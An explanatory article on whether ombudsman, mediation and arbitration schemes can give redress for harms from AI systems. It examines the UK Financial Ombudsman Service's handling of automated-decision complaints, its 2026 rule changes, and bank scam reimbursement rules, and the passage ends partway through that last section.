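# Ombudsman, mediation and arbitration schemes as remedies for harms caused by AI systems

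## What redress without a court means, and why AI harms test it

Ombudsman, mediation and arbitration schemes, known collectively as alternative dispute resolution (ADR), settle disputes outside the courts. In many countries, banks, energy suppliers, phone companies and government departments already answer to such a scheme, which takes complaints that would cost too much to bring before a judge. These schemes aim to provide redress, meaning whatever puts a wrong right for the person harmed, such as money, a corrected decision, an apology, removal of content or a change of practice.

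AI systems now screen job applicants, score borrowers, set prices and advise customers, and some of what they produce is wrong. The people affected often have no practical way to sue. It is not yet clear whether alternative dispute resolution (ADR) can help them instead, because most ADR schemes are older than the technology. Much of the evidence therefore comes from earlier disputes that also involved a hidden cause, many small losses, or several parties who might be responsible.

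### The methods compared

An ombudsman is an independent body that investigates complaints against firms or public bodies, free to the complainant, and recommends or orders a remedy. *Ombudsman schemes and effective access to justice* (Beqiraj, Garahan and Shuttleworth, 2018) traces the modern office to Sweden in 1809, where an official investigated citizens' complaints and reported to parliament. New Zealand was the first English-speaking country to adopt it, in 1962. A 1974 resolution of the International Bar Association described an official who could investigate, recommend corrective action and publish reports. The official could also open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint, which matters a good deal when victims do not know they have been harmed.

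Ombudsmen for private business came later, spreading in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s. Unlike public ombudsmen, they could make binding decisions and could consider whether a firm's decision was right, as well as whether the firm had followed a proper process.

In mediation, a neutral person helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one. In arbitration, the parties agree by contract to let a private decision-maker decide the dispute instead of a court, and the decision is usually binding. In adjudication, a neutral person also reads the evidence and decides. According to *Strengthening ADR frameworks* (2025), a policy paper from the British consumer organisation Which?, an adjudicator's decision typically binds the business, but the consumer can reject it.

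*Defining Consumer Ombudsmen* (Gill and Hirst, 2016) gives the fullest comparison of these methods. The table is based on British consumer practice, and individual schemes differ from it.

| Method | Who must take part | Who gathers the evidence | What standard decides | Whether the result binds | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Anyone properly sued | The parties | The law | Both sides, subject to appeal | The state and the parties |
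| Mediation | Nobody | Nobody has to | Whatever both sides will accept | Only if they sign an agreement | Depends on the scheme |
| Arbitration | Those who agreed to it | Mainly the parties | Usually the law | Usually both sides | Mostly industry |
| Adjudication | Firms in the scheme | Mainly the parties | Usually the law | The firm, if the consumer accepts | Mostly industry |
| Consumer ombudsman | In regulated sectors, often every firm | The ombudsman | The law, then what is fair and reasonable | The firm, if the consumer accepts | Industry, through levies and case fees |
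| Public ombudsman | Public bodies within its remit | The ombudsman | Maladministration or service failure | Usually a recommendation only | Public funds |

A scheme can provide redress only against the firms it covers. Some schemes have compulsory jurisdiction, the legal power to hear complaints against a firm whether or not the firm agrees. In others, membership is voluntary, and a firm that dislikes the results can leave. Which? reports that Ryanair withdrew from its scheme after unfavourable decisions, leaving its passengers to turn to the courts.

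The evidence column matters most for AI. A court or an arbitrator mainly weighs what the parties bring. An ombudsman works inquisitorially, which means that staff frame the complaint, ask the firm for documents and reach their own view of the facts, mostly in writing or by telephone. A customer who suspects that an automated system has harmed her does not have to know what evidence to ask for. One academic Gill and Hirst interviewed called this doing the consumer's "donkey work", and thought arbitration and adjudication schemes generally don't do it.

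The "fair and reasonable" standard gives the ombudsman more discretion than a judge has. The ombudsman starts from the law but may depart from it where it would give an unfair result in the individual case. This could help someone whose treatment by an algorithm was plainly poor but broke no clear rule. However, the decision sets no precedent, so many people with the same grievance may each have to bring their own complaint.

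According to Gill and Hirst, the legal scholars Horst Eidenmüller and Martin Engel argue that consumer ADR enforces rights incompletely, lacks due process and gives businesses perverse incentives to settle. An early critic called the ombudsman "a public pacifier", a cheap way to quiet complaints without changing anything. Gill and Hirst are more favourable, but they wrote for Ombudsman Services, a body that ran such schemes, and they drew on published literature and ten interviews. They warn that practice may differ from what experts think ombudsmen should do, so their comparison is best read as an account of how the schemes are designed.

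### Why AI harms rarely reach a court

A person has to know that something happened before they can sue. The police in Pittsburgh began using a predictive algorithm in February 2017, and the public learned of it only in October 2018, from an academic paper. Such secrecy is common. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. The United Nations Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of experts, said in 2025 that remedy relies on transparency, and that people who do not know a system is in use struggle to see how it affects them.

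Knowing about the system may not be enough, because its workings are hidden too. A modern model learns from data instead of following written rules, so even its developer may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently, and rebuilding the system may not reproduce the error. Commercial secrecy can also stop people from checking a result. Teachers in Houston went to court over an algorithm that rated their performance and could lead to their dismissal. They could not check their scores because the company behind it, the SAS Institute, treated the method as a trade secret. The teachers eventually had some success in 2017, but they were suing to protect their careers, a reason few consumers have.

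A claim also needs a defendant. The usual distinction is between the developer, who builds an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it on or for other people, but real supply chains are longer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that supply computing power, data, models and specialist services such as fine-tuning, as well as the firm whose name the customer sees. One system's output often becomes another's input. Since different inputs can lead to the same output, nobody can reliably work backwards from a bad result to the component that caused it. This makes it hard to show which system, and which company or public body, caused a given harm, which is the problem of attribution. The supply chain also makes attribution harder in practice, because each firm can plausibly blame the next.

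The last obstacle is the size of the loss. Diffuse harm is harm spread over many people, each of whom may lose too little to bring a claim. Suppose, as an invented example, that an energy supplier buys a pricing model from a software company. The model has a fault, and over a year it overcharges 100,000 customers by £40 each. The total harm is £4 million. For a single customer, suing makes sense only if

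chance of winning × £40 > costs she cannot recover.

A customer owed £40 by a supplier who values the forms, the waiting and a day off work at £60 would be £20 worse off for suing, even if she were certain to win. If all 100,000 customers in her position make the same calculation and don't sue, the supplier keeps £4 million that a court would have made it repay.

Small individual harms are also hard to recognise as harms. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used hiring software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. To each applicant, the decision looked like an ordinary rejection. Only someone who could see all the rejections together could see the pattern, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission eventually brought the case.

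Collective lawsuits are the traditional remedy for this kind of harm. An EU directive of 2020 allows approved bodies, such as consumer organisations, to sue on behalf of a group. This spreads the cost, but someone must still discover the overcharge and obtain the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software and lets a court presume a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence, but it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a £40 overcharge.

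AI combines these difficulties in decisions made at very large scale, but none of them is unique to AI. Faulty spreadsheets have overcharged people for decades, and scholars were writing about responsibility lost among "many hands" in computing long before commercial language models.

### The steps to a remedy

A person harmed by an AI system has to notice the harm, find the responsible party, complain, prove the case and receive a remedy. Failure at any of these steps usually ends the matter. The steps do not always come in that order, since someone may collect evidence before knowing where to send it, or complain to three bodies before finding the right one.

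People have to notice both that they lost something and that a machine was involved. Our energy customer may see a bill that looks high and blame the weather.

A person with a complaint about an AI system has to identify both the company responsible and a body that will hear the complaint. B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector*, a paper from a UN Human Rights Office project, notes that people with grievances about technology have trouble with both, partly because the business relationships are complex. A scheme that covers the deployer, the company using the AI system, makes this much easier. An energy customer, for example, can complain about her supplier and leave the supplier to settle any dispute with the software company. This works less well when the supplier answers that it cannot inspect the model either.

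A complaint normally starts with the firm, because most ombudsmen will not take a case until the firm has had a chance to resolve it. Firms sometimes respond badly. When a user described a troubling exchange with a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive of the association publicly accused her of lying, and later retracted the accusation. Many people do not complain at all. The British government's consumer survey for the year to April 2024, cited in a Which? paper, found that 22% of those with a problem took no action over it, and that the seller did nothing in a quarter of cases. The survey covered only problems that people had noticed. Awareness of the next stage is also poor, with only 20% of people recognising the term ADR, according to an older figure in the same paper.

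The law's default rules disadvantage people harmed by AI most when they have to prove their case. The burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact, normally lies with the person complaining, who loses if the evidence is insufficient. With AI, the firm holds nearly all of that evidence. The United Nations working group suggested moving the burden to businesses and public authorities. A milder option is a presumption of causation, a rule that treats the cause as proved once certain easier facts are shown, unless the other side disproves it. The European Commission proposed one for AI, along with court powers to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew the proposal in February 2025 for lack of agreement. An ombudsman's inquiries also partly make up for the complainant's lack of evidence, provided that the firm kept usable records and the ombudsman's staff can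 understand them.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four forms of remedy: recourse, which stops the harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention, which acts before it occurs. The supplier can refund £40 on its own, but fixing the model may require the developer's help, and the developer is probably outside the scheme's jurisdiction. Some losses cannot be reversed. After an algorithm assigned British pupils their exam grades in 2020, the authorities went back to teachers' assessments, which corrected the grades but did not make up for the distress or the opportunities lost in the meantime.

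Attaching numbers to the steps shows where the money goes missing. The following rates are invented, but they are not especially gloomy.

- One customer in ten notices the overcharge: 10,000 people.
- Half of them trace it to the supplier's pricing: 5,000.
- One in five of those complains: 1,000.
- Half of the complainants can prove it: 500.

Refunds come to 500 × £40 = £20,000, or 0.5% of the harm. If an ombudsman investigated so well that all 1,000 complaints succeeded, refunds would double to £40,000. The supplier would still keep 99% of the money, because better fact-finding does almost nothing for the 99,000 people who don't complain.

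A case fee, the charge a firm pays a scheme for each complaint handled against it, adds more to the supplier's costs than the refunds do. With an invented fee of £500 per case, 1,000 successful complaints would cost the supplier £540,000 in fees and refunds. The supplier would still keep some of the £4 million unless about 7,400 customers, over 7% of all those affected, complained successfully. The fees go to the scheme, so customers who don't complain are no better off.

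The remaining possibility is to treat the overcharge as a systemic issue, meaning a fault that affects many people alike. One complaint may reveal such a fault but cannot repair it for everyone else. If some authority can then order refunds for everyone affected, customers recover the whole £4 million and the pass rates no longer matter. So how a scheme deals with people who never complained may matter more than how fairly it handles the complaints it receives. Mediation is weakest here, because a private agreement with one customer can leave the model running and the other customers uninformed.

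Someone has to aggregate complaints to spot a systemic issue. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) found that complaints about one municipality's algorithm go to the caseworker responsible for the individual file. According to the system's documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. The study concluded that officials might well be dealing with complaints one at a time, in which case the developers who could fix a repeated error would never learn of it.

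### What happened after recorded AI incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available count of how often people harmed by AI get any redress. It examines what was done after the incidents in all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. The team developed its categories by hand from 200 incidents, chosen at random from the 671 that had led to more than discussion, and then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to apply them to the full set.

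| Goal | Share of incidents | Actions, with number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 54% | Statement by the responsible party (541), public outcry (95) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigation (357), start of legal action (176) |
| Remedy | 15% | Penalties (114), compensation (65) |
| Reform | 28% | Removal or recall (121), design change (112), change of law or policy (79), discontinuation (47) |

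Compensation appeared in 65 incidents, about 6%. Most of the 15% under "remedy" consists of fines, bans and similar penalties, and fines normally go to the state. The most common response by far was a statement from the party responsible, and these statements included denials as well as apologies. The amounts people received varied widely. A background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief to customers over inaccurate reports, while a court in Milan ordered Google to pay one entrepreneur €3,800 for what its autocomplete suggested about him.

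The 6% is a rough figure. The model classified actions correctly 87% of the time when checked against human coders on 200 incidents, but with only 20 of those incidents per category, the count for a rare action could be well off. The repository also relies mainly on public sources such as news reports, which favour dramatic cases and miss private settlements. This is a gap for ADR because ombudsmen investigate in private. The study's list of actors also has no separate entry for ombudsmen, mediators or arbitrators. A bank that quietly refunded a customer on an ombudsman's order would probably not appear. The study does show that even AI harms prominent enough for journalists to cover seldom lead to visible payment.

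People also have few rights to complain specifically about AI. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examined government documents, including North Carolina's laws and bills, and found none in force that let a claimant learn of AI's role, challenge it or have an error corrected. For now, most people must rely on schemes built for other purposes.

### A yardstick for the schemes

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights contain a widely used test for such schemes. They start from the view that courts, even good ones, cannot carry the burden of every alleged abuse, and that states should provide non-judicial routes alongside them. Principle 31 lists what makes those routes effective. The criteria grew out of five pilot projects, described in the UN Human Rights Council's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011). A scheme should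 be:

- **Legitimate:** its users trust it, and the parties cannot interfere with its conduct.
- **Accessible:** people know it exists and get help with barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal.
- **Predictable:** it has a known procedure, rough timings and clear possible outcomes.
- **Equitable:** complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need.
- **Transparent:** it keeps the parties informed and publishes enough about its performance.
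- **Rights-compatible:** its remedies accord with international human rights.
- **A source of continuous learning:** it uses patterns in complaints to prevent further harm.
- **Based on engagement and dialogue:** it consults its users and seeks agreed solutions. This applies only to schemes that companies help to run, since a firm cannot fairly be both the subject of a complaint and its sole judge.

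For AI harms, the hardest criteria to meet are equitable access to information, which relates to the problem of proof, and continuous learning, which relates to the 99,000 customers who never complained. But the criteria are mostly about process, and they omit two things that matter in the pricing example: what share of the people harmed received anything, and whether the scheme can compel a firm to take part.

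## The UK Financial Ombudsman Service and complaints about automated decisions

Parliament created the Financial Ombudsman Service under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to settle individual complaints by consumers and small businesses against financial businesses. Its jurisdiction is compulsory for the firms that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the industry's conduct regulator, supervises, so a British bank cannot opt out. The Service resolves more than 200,000 cases a year in an industry that has used automated credit scoring for decades, so it should receive complaints about AI if any scheme does.

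### From the firm's reply to a binding decision

Suppose a lender's scoring system rejects a woman's car loan application because it has wrongly matched her with a stranger who defaulted. The lender tells her only that she did not meet its lending criteria.

She has to complain to the lender first. The lender has up to eight weeks to answer, according to the Wikipedia article *Financial Ombudsman Service*, and may repeat what it already told her. She can then go to the Service, where an investigator asks both sides for information and gives a first assessment. The mix-up would probably come to light at this stage, because the investigator can ask what data the system used. If either side rejects the assessment, an ombudsman reviews the case, sometimes sends a provisional decision for comment, and then makes a final one.

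Only the customer can reject the final decision. If she accepts it, it legally binds the lender, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our response to the Ethics and Integrity Commission Ombudsman Review* (2026). She will probably then lose the right to sue for anything more. The remedy may be compensation, an apology or a corrected credit file, and the corrected file is probably worth the most to her.

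The ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case", taking into account the law, regulators' rules and guidance, industry codes and, where appropriate, good industry practice. A lender can therefore lose without breaking a specific rule. For example, if other lenders routinely check a doubtful match before refusing someone, an ombudsman could find that a lender acted unfairly by not doing so.

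The ombudsman can order a firm to pay only up to an award limit of several hundred thousand pounds. It can recommend more, but the firm may ignore the recommendation. This limit hardly matters for a refused car loan. The ombudsman also cannot grant declarations, which are binding statements of how to interpret a contract or the law, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's August policy statement, *Modernising the Redress System* (2026). That restriction could matter more for AI, because anyone who wants a ruling that a whole type of credit scoring is unlawful needs to go to court.

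The firm pays a case fee of several hundred pounds whether it wins or loses. The main exceptions are complaints that the Service rejects at the start or finds frivolous. In a £40 dispute, paying the customer costs far less than defending the case, even if the complaint is weak. Firms dislike this, and it is one source of the "perverse incentives" that critics of consumer ADR object to. The Service plans to consult on fees that better reflect the work each dispute requires.

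### How many people complain, and how many win

The Service resolved over 220,000 cases in 2025/26, almost half of them within three months (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*). Its uphold rate, the share of decided complaints that the complainant wins at least partly, has been falling.

| Period and type of complaint | Uphold rate |
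|---|---|
| 2023/24, all complaints | 37% |
| 2024/25, all complaints | 34% |
| July to December 2024, brought by consumers themselves | about 37% |
| July to December 2024, brought by professional representatives | about 25% |
| 2025/26, all complaints | 30% |
| October to December 2025, all complaints | 27% |
| October to December 2025, without motor finance | 31% |

The decline may have causes other than ombudsmen becoming harsher. In late 2024, professional representatives, who bring complaints in return for a share of any award, won less often than people who complained for themselves, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A year later, the Service found no unfair treatment in a batch of more than 7,000 motor finance cases, which it said lowered the quarterly figure. New complaints have also fallen, from 73,700 in July to September 2024 to 46,300 in the same months of 2025. The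 Service now charges professional representatives for bringing cases, to make them consider the merits first.

There is disagreement over what counts as a successful complaint. The Chartered Insurance Institute's *Statement on proposed changes to Financial Ombudsman Service business complaints records* (2023) described the uphold rate as the share of complaints with a "change in outcome", meaning that the complainant ended up better off than when the case reached the Service. A small improvement counts the same as a full refund. *FOS rejects claim it inflates complaint success rate* (Tuahene, 2024) reports that University of Warwick academics found cases in which the Service had essentially rejected the complaint but still recorded a success. Some complainants in upheld cases had received only £50 to £300. The academics put the success rate at around 24%, compared with the 37% the Service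 reported.

The Service replied that the academics had looked at only 99 cases, less than 0.05% of a year's caseload, and had overlooked the value of a clear answer. The size of the sample matters less than how the academics chose it. A random sample of 99 cases would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the true rate would still be below 37%. But Tuahene notes that the Service's website omits some complaints that end informally, so a sample of published decisions might not represent the rest. Some complainants also want something other than money. A corrected credit file costs the lender almost nothing and could be all that the woman refused a car loan needs. A small payment can be enough for others, since £50 would more than repay somebody overcharged by £40.

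The Financial Ombudsman Service reports that complainants withdrew or abandoned around 23,000 of the more than 225,000 cases it resolved in 2024/25 (over 10%) before a first assessment. Not all of these cases involved customers who gave up in frustration, since professional representatives dropped more than a third of their complaints that year. The Service reported that this share fell to 19% between April and December 2025. But pursuing a complaint does take a lot of effort. When key information arrives late, a first assessment takes over three weeks longer on average, and in around 500 cases a year the Service asks for further information at least ten times.

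The Service plans to add a registration stage, which will hold a complaint back until it is "ready to investigate". It began planning pilots for October 2026, starting with fraud and scams, and will not change the formal rules before April 2027. Around a quarter of people in a YouGov survey said that earlier requests for information could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. The Service says that the new stage changes when people supply information and does not require them to prove more. Supplying information early may still be hard for customers complaining about algorithms, because they often have no evidence beyond the refusal itself.

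### Why so few complaints mention AI

In February the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told an FCA review of AI in retail finance that it was receiving "very few complaints about a firm's use of AI". It also cited a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which about three quarters of UK firms were using AI.

One possible explanation is that AI is not yet doing much harm to customers. The three-quarters figure counts firms, so a firm that uses a language model to summarise meetings counts the same as one that lets a model refuse loans. According to the review's report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), firms' higher-risk uses involving customers were still relatively limited.

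People may also suffer harm without noticing it, like the job applicants whom iTutorGroup's software rejected. Which?'s *Bridging the Gap* found that some people who complain to a firm stop there because they don't know the Service could help. But it also found that most people had heard of the Service, so for AI harms the more serious obstacle is probably that customers can't see the algorithm.

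Complaints about automated decisions may also be recorded under other categories. The Service's annual table sorts cases by product, with 37,700 about motor hire purchase in 2025/26, 32,900 about current accounts and 22,800 about credit cards. If a bank wrongly refused someone a credit card because of a model's output, the complaint would be counted among the credit card cases. The investigator may not find out that a model was involved if neither the customer nor the bank mentions it. Even if a model had caused the problem in 1% of the cases resolved last year, or 2,200 complaints, the table would not show it.

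All these explanations could be partly true, and the published figures are not enough to tell them apart. The Service could learn more by randomly sampling a few hundred complaints about refused credit, insurance prices and frozen accounts, and asking each firm whether an automated system made or influenced the decision. Without such a check, the low count is weak evidence that AI does little harm.

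The Complaints Commissioner (2024), an independent official who reviews complaints about the FCA, described a case in which a bank rejected a credit card application. The applicant believed the cause was lending decisions made by "'bots' that are not fit for purpose". The Financial Ombudsman Service did not uphold the complaint. It found that the bank was entitled to refuse because the applicant had not met its lending criteria and it had followed its internal processes.

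The applicant then complained to the FCA that it was letting banks rely on faulty automation, and called this a systemic problem. The FCA replied that its complaints scheme did not cover complaints about its rules, but it passed the information to the staff who supervise the bank. The Commissioner agreed that the scheme excluded the complaint, and noted that the applicant had offered no evidence about the wider industry. After seeing the FCA's confidential account, the Commissioner was satisfied that the FCA had properly considered the information, but could not tell the applicant what the FCA had done.

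The Service may well have been right, since nobody is entitled to a credit card. But the applicant objected that the system took no account of individual circumstances, and a finding that the bank followed its own process does not address that objection if the process is at fault. The Commissioner's report mentions no test of how accurately the system judged applicants. The applicant could not have supplied one from a single refusal, and the bank held everyone else's records. Any investigation of a possible systemic issue took place without the complainant seeing it.

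### What firms would need to record and explain

The Financial Ombudsman Service asked the FCA to set clear expectations for firms that automate decisions, because its investigators can ask only for records that exist. It wants firms to explain clearly to both the Service and the customer how AI contributed to an outcome, and to be able to show how the decision fits the Consumer Duty, an FCA requirement to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It also asked for clarity on record keeping, on how customers can reach a human, and on disputes in which no human took part, such as those between a customer's AI agent and a bank's chatbot.

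The Service was also concerned about software that prioritises incoming messages. Such systems can speed up replies, but a rigid one may miss a customer whose difficulties don't fit its categories. The Service wants firms to produce evidence that their sorting identifies vulnerable customers. It also wants customers to know that they can ask for human review and a plain English explanation where AI influenced the result.

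For the woman refused a car loan, a useful record would include the data the system held about her, her score, the pass mark, the version of the model and whether a person had looked at the result. An investigator could use that record to spot the stranger's debt quickly, whereas the score alone could only confirm what she already knew, that she had failed the lending criteria.

Citizens Advice, a charity that advises the public, went further in its submission to the same FCA review, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*. It called for readable records of AI decisions and supported a statutory right to an explanation. It also warned that consumers currently have limited ways to seek redress for algorithmic decisions.

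Mills reached similar conclusions about what a person needs to contest a decision. Consumers have to recognise that something has gone wrong, firms need records of what happened, and somebody must understand the system well enough to explain it. Consumers also need a clear route for complaints, even when the transaction involved companies outside traditional finance.

Mills found that firms remain accountable for outcomes even when they do not fully control how a supplier's model behaves. British rules also make named senior managers personally accountable for their areas of the business. A complainant can therefore pursue the lender alone, much as the energy customer can pursue her energy company.

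But the lender may still be unable to explain the decision. Many firms told the review that they knew little about how the models they buy work, and Mills expects errors to become harder to trace as one firm's systems come to depend on another's. The ombudsman must decide the case even without a usable explanation. A test based on fairness allows the ombudsman to count the missing explanation against the lender, which chose the model and could have demanded better records from its supplier. It is not yet clear how ombudsmen will treat a lender that honestly cannot say why its model refused someone.

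### Advice from an unregulated AI platform

Whether someone can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about bad financial advice depends on who provided it. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer to cash in her pension, she can complain about the bank. If a general-purpose chatbot gives her the same advice, she can't use the Service, which says that advice from unregulated AI platforms is outside its remit.

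The gap comes from how British law defines financial regulation. A business needs FCA authorisation when it carries on listed activities commercially, such as giving personal investment advice. Mills describes general-purpose AI tools as shaping people's financial decisions "without clearly undertaking regulated activities". A chatbot's developer may therefore influence many pensions without legally being a financial firm, in which case the Service has nobody it can order to pay.

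The research company Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 British bank customers for the Mills review in April 2026. Only 40% knew that there is no formal route to recourse when financial advice from a general-purpose AI service goes wrong. The others either did not know or believed that some protection existed. About a quarter agreed that such tools give reliable financial information or advice. Citizens Advice reports that some of its clients have already been harmed by acting on bad advice from language models. Consumer law may help in some cases, according to Mills, but people relying on it could easily face the court costs that an ombudsman exists to avoid.

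Responsibility will often be less clear. Some financial firms have built apps that run inside ChatGPT, so a customer may not know whether a mistake came from the firm, the model's developer or the platform. If the chatbot misdescribes an insurance policy and the insurer's app then sells it, the Service could presumably examine the insurer's part but not the chatbot's. AI agents that move money or switch accounts for their users will raise the same problem with larger sums. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify who is liable when an agent acts, and set standards for recording what the agent was authorised to do and what it did.

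Mills also recommends that the FCA review the boundary within three to six months of the July 2026 report. The FCA could issue new guidance on what counts as regulated advice, but the Treasury defines the boundary, so the regulator cannot bring chatbots into the scheme by itself. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, so regulation that drove general-purpose tools away from financial questions would leave some people with no advice at all. This risk is a reason to design the obligations carefully, but it is a rather weak reason to leave people without redress.

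### The rules that changed in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Service changed both its test and its grounds for turning complaints away. Its consultation between March and May had received 92 responses from firms, trade bodies, consumer groups and individuals.

The revised "fair and reasonable" test makes explicit that ombudsmen must apply the law, rules and standards that were relevant when the firm acted. The Financial Ombudsman Service says this clarifies its existing practice, and few respondents objected. An ombudsman should therefore judge a lender's use of AI in a 2026 decision by the standards of 2026, even if lenders have learned to test their models better by the time the complaint arrives.

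The disagreement was over a proposal to remove "good industry practice" from the test. Firms supported it because they wanted ombudsmen to keep to formal rules, so that they could know in advance what the Service would expect of them. The complaint about unpredictability is old. The chair of a House of Commons committee once told Abby Thomas, then chief ombudsman, that two identical cases could be "treated completely differently", according to the UK Parliament's record. City AM's *Financial Ombudsman Service branded ‘unfit for purpose’* quoted a think-tank critic who argued that unpredictable awards favour large firms, which can set money aside for them, over smaller and more innovative ones. The Service replied that it had helped millions of consumers to resolve their problems.

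Firms have a fair point about consistency, and it applies to AI. A small lender that buys a scoring model needs some idea of what testing and record keeping will satisfy an ombudsman. Customers also benefit from consistency. If a faulty model refuses a thousand people for the same bad reason, it would be hard to defend results that depended on which ombudsman handled each complaint.

Consumer groups and charities answered that regulators tend to write rules after harm has occurred, as with fraud and financial abuse, and feared that vulnerable customers would lose most. Their argument seems stronger than the firms' for a technology changing as fast as AI. Without "good industry practice", an ombudsman might struggle to criticise a lender for skipping a check that every competent rival performed but no regulator had yet required. The Consumer Duty would fill part of the gap, since it applies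 whatever technology a firm uses. The Service has kept the phrase for now because a Financial Services and Markets Bill before Parliament also deals with the test.

The new dismissal grounds let an ombudsman reject a complaint without considering its merits. Several of them existed before 2015, when the Service dropped them to comply with alternative dispute resolution regulations that the government has since revoked. An ombudsman can now dismiss a complaint if the complainant behaves abusively, if a regulator is already dealing with the issue, or if the firm has already reviewed the matter properly under a formal redress scheme. An ombudsman can also dismiss a complaint for "other compelling reasons", and the examples given include complaints about a firm's legitimate commercial judgment.

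That example could affect complaints like the credit card applicant's. Lending criteria are a matter of commercial judgment, and a bank could argue that its choice of scoring system is too. An ombudsman who accepted this might dismiss the complaint without asking whether the system worked. The word "legitimate" gives some protection, because a bank would struggle to argue that mistaking a customer for someone else was a legitimate use of its commercial judgment. But a customer who doesn't know why the system refused her can't easily show that it made that kind of mistake.

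Consumer groups objected that the general ground was too broad, and many respondents wanted a clear line between managing cases and judging them. The Service replied that dismissal would remain discretionary and that senior staff would at first make the decisions under the general ground. It dismissed just over 1,000 complaints in 2024/25, fewer than one in 200. It has promised to report on the effects of the new rules after their first year.

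The new rules also say that once the Service has considered a matter, the customer can reopen it only with new factual evidence that is likely to change the outcome, not just a new argument. A regulator's later discovery that a lender's model was faulty would probably qualify, but the customer would have to hear about it.

The Service had proposed that an ombudsman could dismiss a complaint if the customer had suffered no "material" financial loss. Respondents, including consumer groups, objected that a sum that looks trivial to a bank may matter a great deal to a low-income household. The Service removed the word "material", so an ombudsman cannot use this ground to dismiss a complaint about a £40 overcharge merely because the amount is small.

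## UK bank scam reimbursement and motor finance redress

The Financial Ombudsman Service decides complaints one at a time, so it mostly helps people who complain. Britain also has two schemes that set payments by rule for a whole group. One refunds people whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers. The other is meant to compensate car buyers whose lenders paid dealers commission without properly disclosing it. Neither scheme was designed for AI, but both avoid the need to prove whose fault each loss was, a problem that defeats many complaints about AI.

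### Who qualifies for a scam refund

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. Banks used to refund these losses under a voluntary code, with uneven results. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Firms that had not signed refunded 17%, excluding TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee. Parliament legislated in 2023, and the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for payments from 7 October 2024.

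Under the PSR's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), individuals, very small businesses and charities qualify for reimbursement if they sent the money between UK accounts over Faster Payments, which carries most online transfers, or CHAPS, which carries large same-day ones. The rule does not cover international transfers, disputes with a genuine trader over poor goods, or the many cryptocurrency scams in which the victim first moves money to her own account at an exchange.

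Victims must report the scam within 13 months of the last payment. Their bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning that the payment was probably a scam. Gross negligence means a "significant degree of carelessness", and the bank must prove it. The bank cannot refuse for gross negligence, or deduct the excess, if a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to protect herself.

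The bank normally has five business days to pay. It can pause this deadline while it waits for information, but it must decide by the 35th business day. A customer who disagrees with the decision can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

### A £10,000 loss

Suppose a fraudster uses AI to clone a man's voice, then calls his mother and begs her to pay a £10,000 debt at once. She sends the money to an account at another bank. The reimbursement rule covers every method of deception, so she does not have to show that the caller used AI or whose AI it was.

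The victim's bank must tell the receiving bank about the claim within two business hours and give it a chance to respond, but the victim's bank alone decides whether she qualifies. If she does, it refunds her and then reclaims half from the receiving bank. Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, maintains the *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026) that determine these amounts.

| What happens | The woman receives | Her bank bears | The receiving bank bears |
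|---|---|---|---|
| Her bank deducts the £100 excess | £9,900 | £4,950 | £4,950 |
| Her bank waives the excess | £10,000 | £5,050 | £4,950 |
| She counts as vulnerable | £10,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Her bank refuses, and the ombudsman later orders it to pay £9,900 | £9,900 | £9,900 | £0 |

The rule in the last row gives sending banks a reason to decide claims properly the first time. The receiving bank owes nothing towards a refund that the sending bank makes after closing the claim, even if an ombudsman ordered it. A sending bank that wrongly refuses a claim therefore pays the whole refund, and usually the ombudsman's case fee too.

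If the money passed through accounts at two receiving banks, each would contribute in proportion to what it received. If one received £7,000 and the other £3,000, they would pay £3,465 and £1,485 of the £4,950.

The sending and receiving banks both pay, although neither committed the fraud and nobody has to find that either was careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) charges the receiving bank because that bank provides the account the fraudster uses and, in the PSR's view, needs a financial incentive to detect fraud. Before October 2024, receiving banks generally paid nothing.

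### What the refund rule has achieved

The latest official data cover the 18 months to the end of March 2026. Banks refunded 88% of the money lost to qualifying scams, according to PSR (2026), and closed 82% of claims within five business days. Only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims were in scope, so the rule excluded nearly a third.

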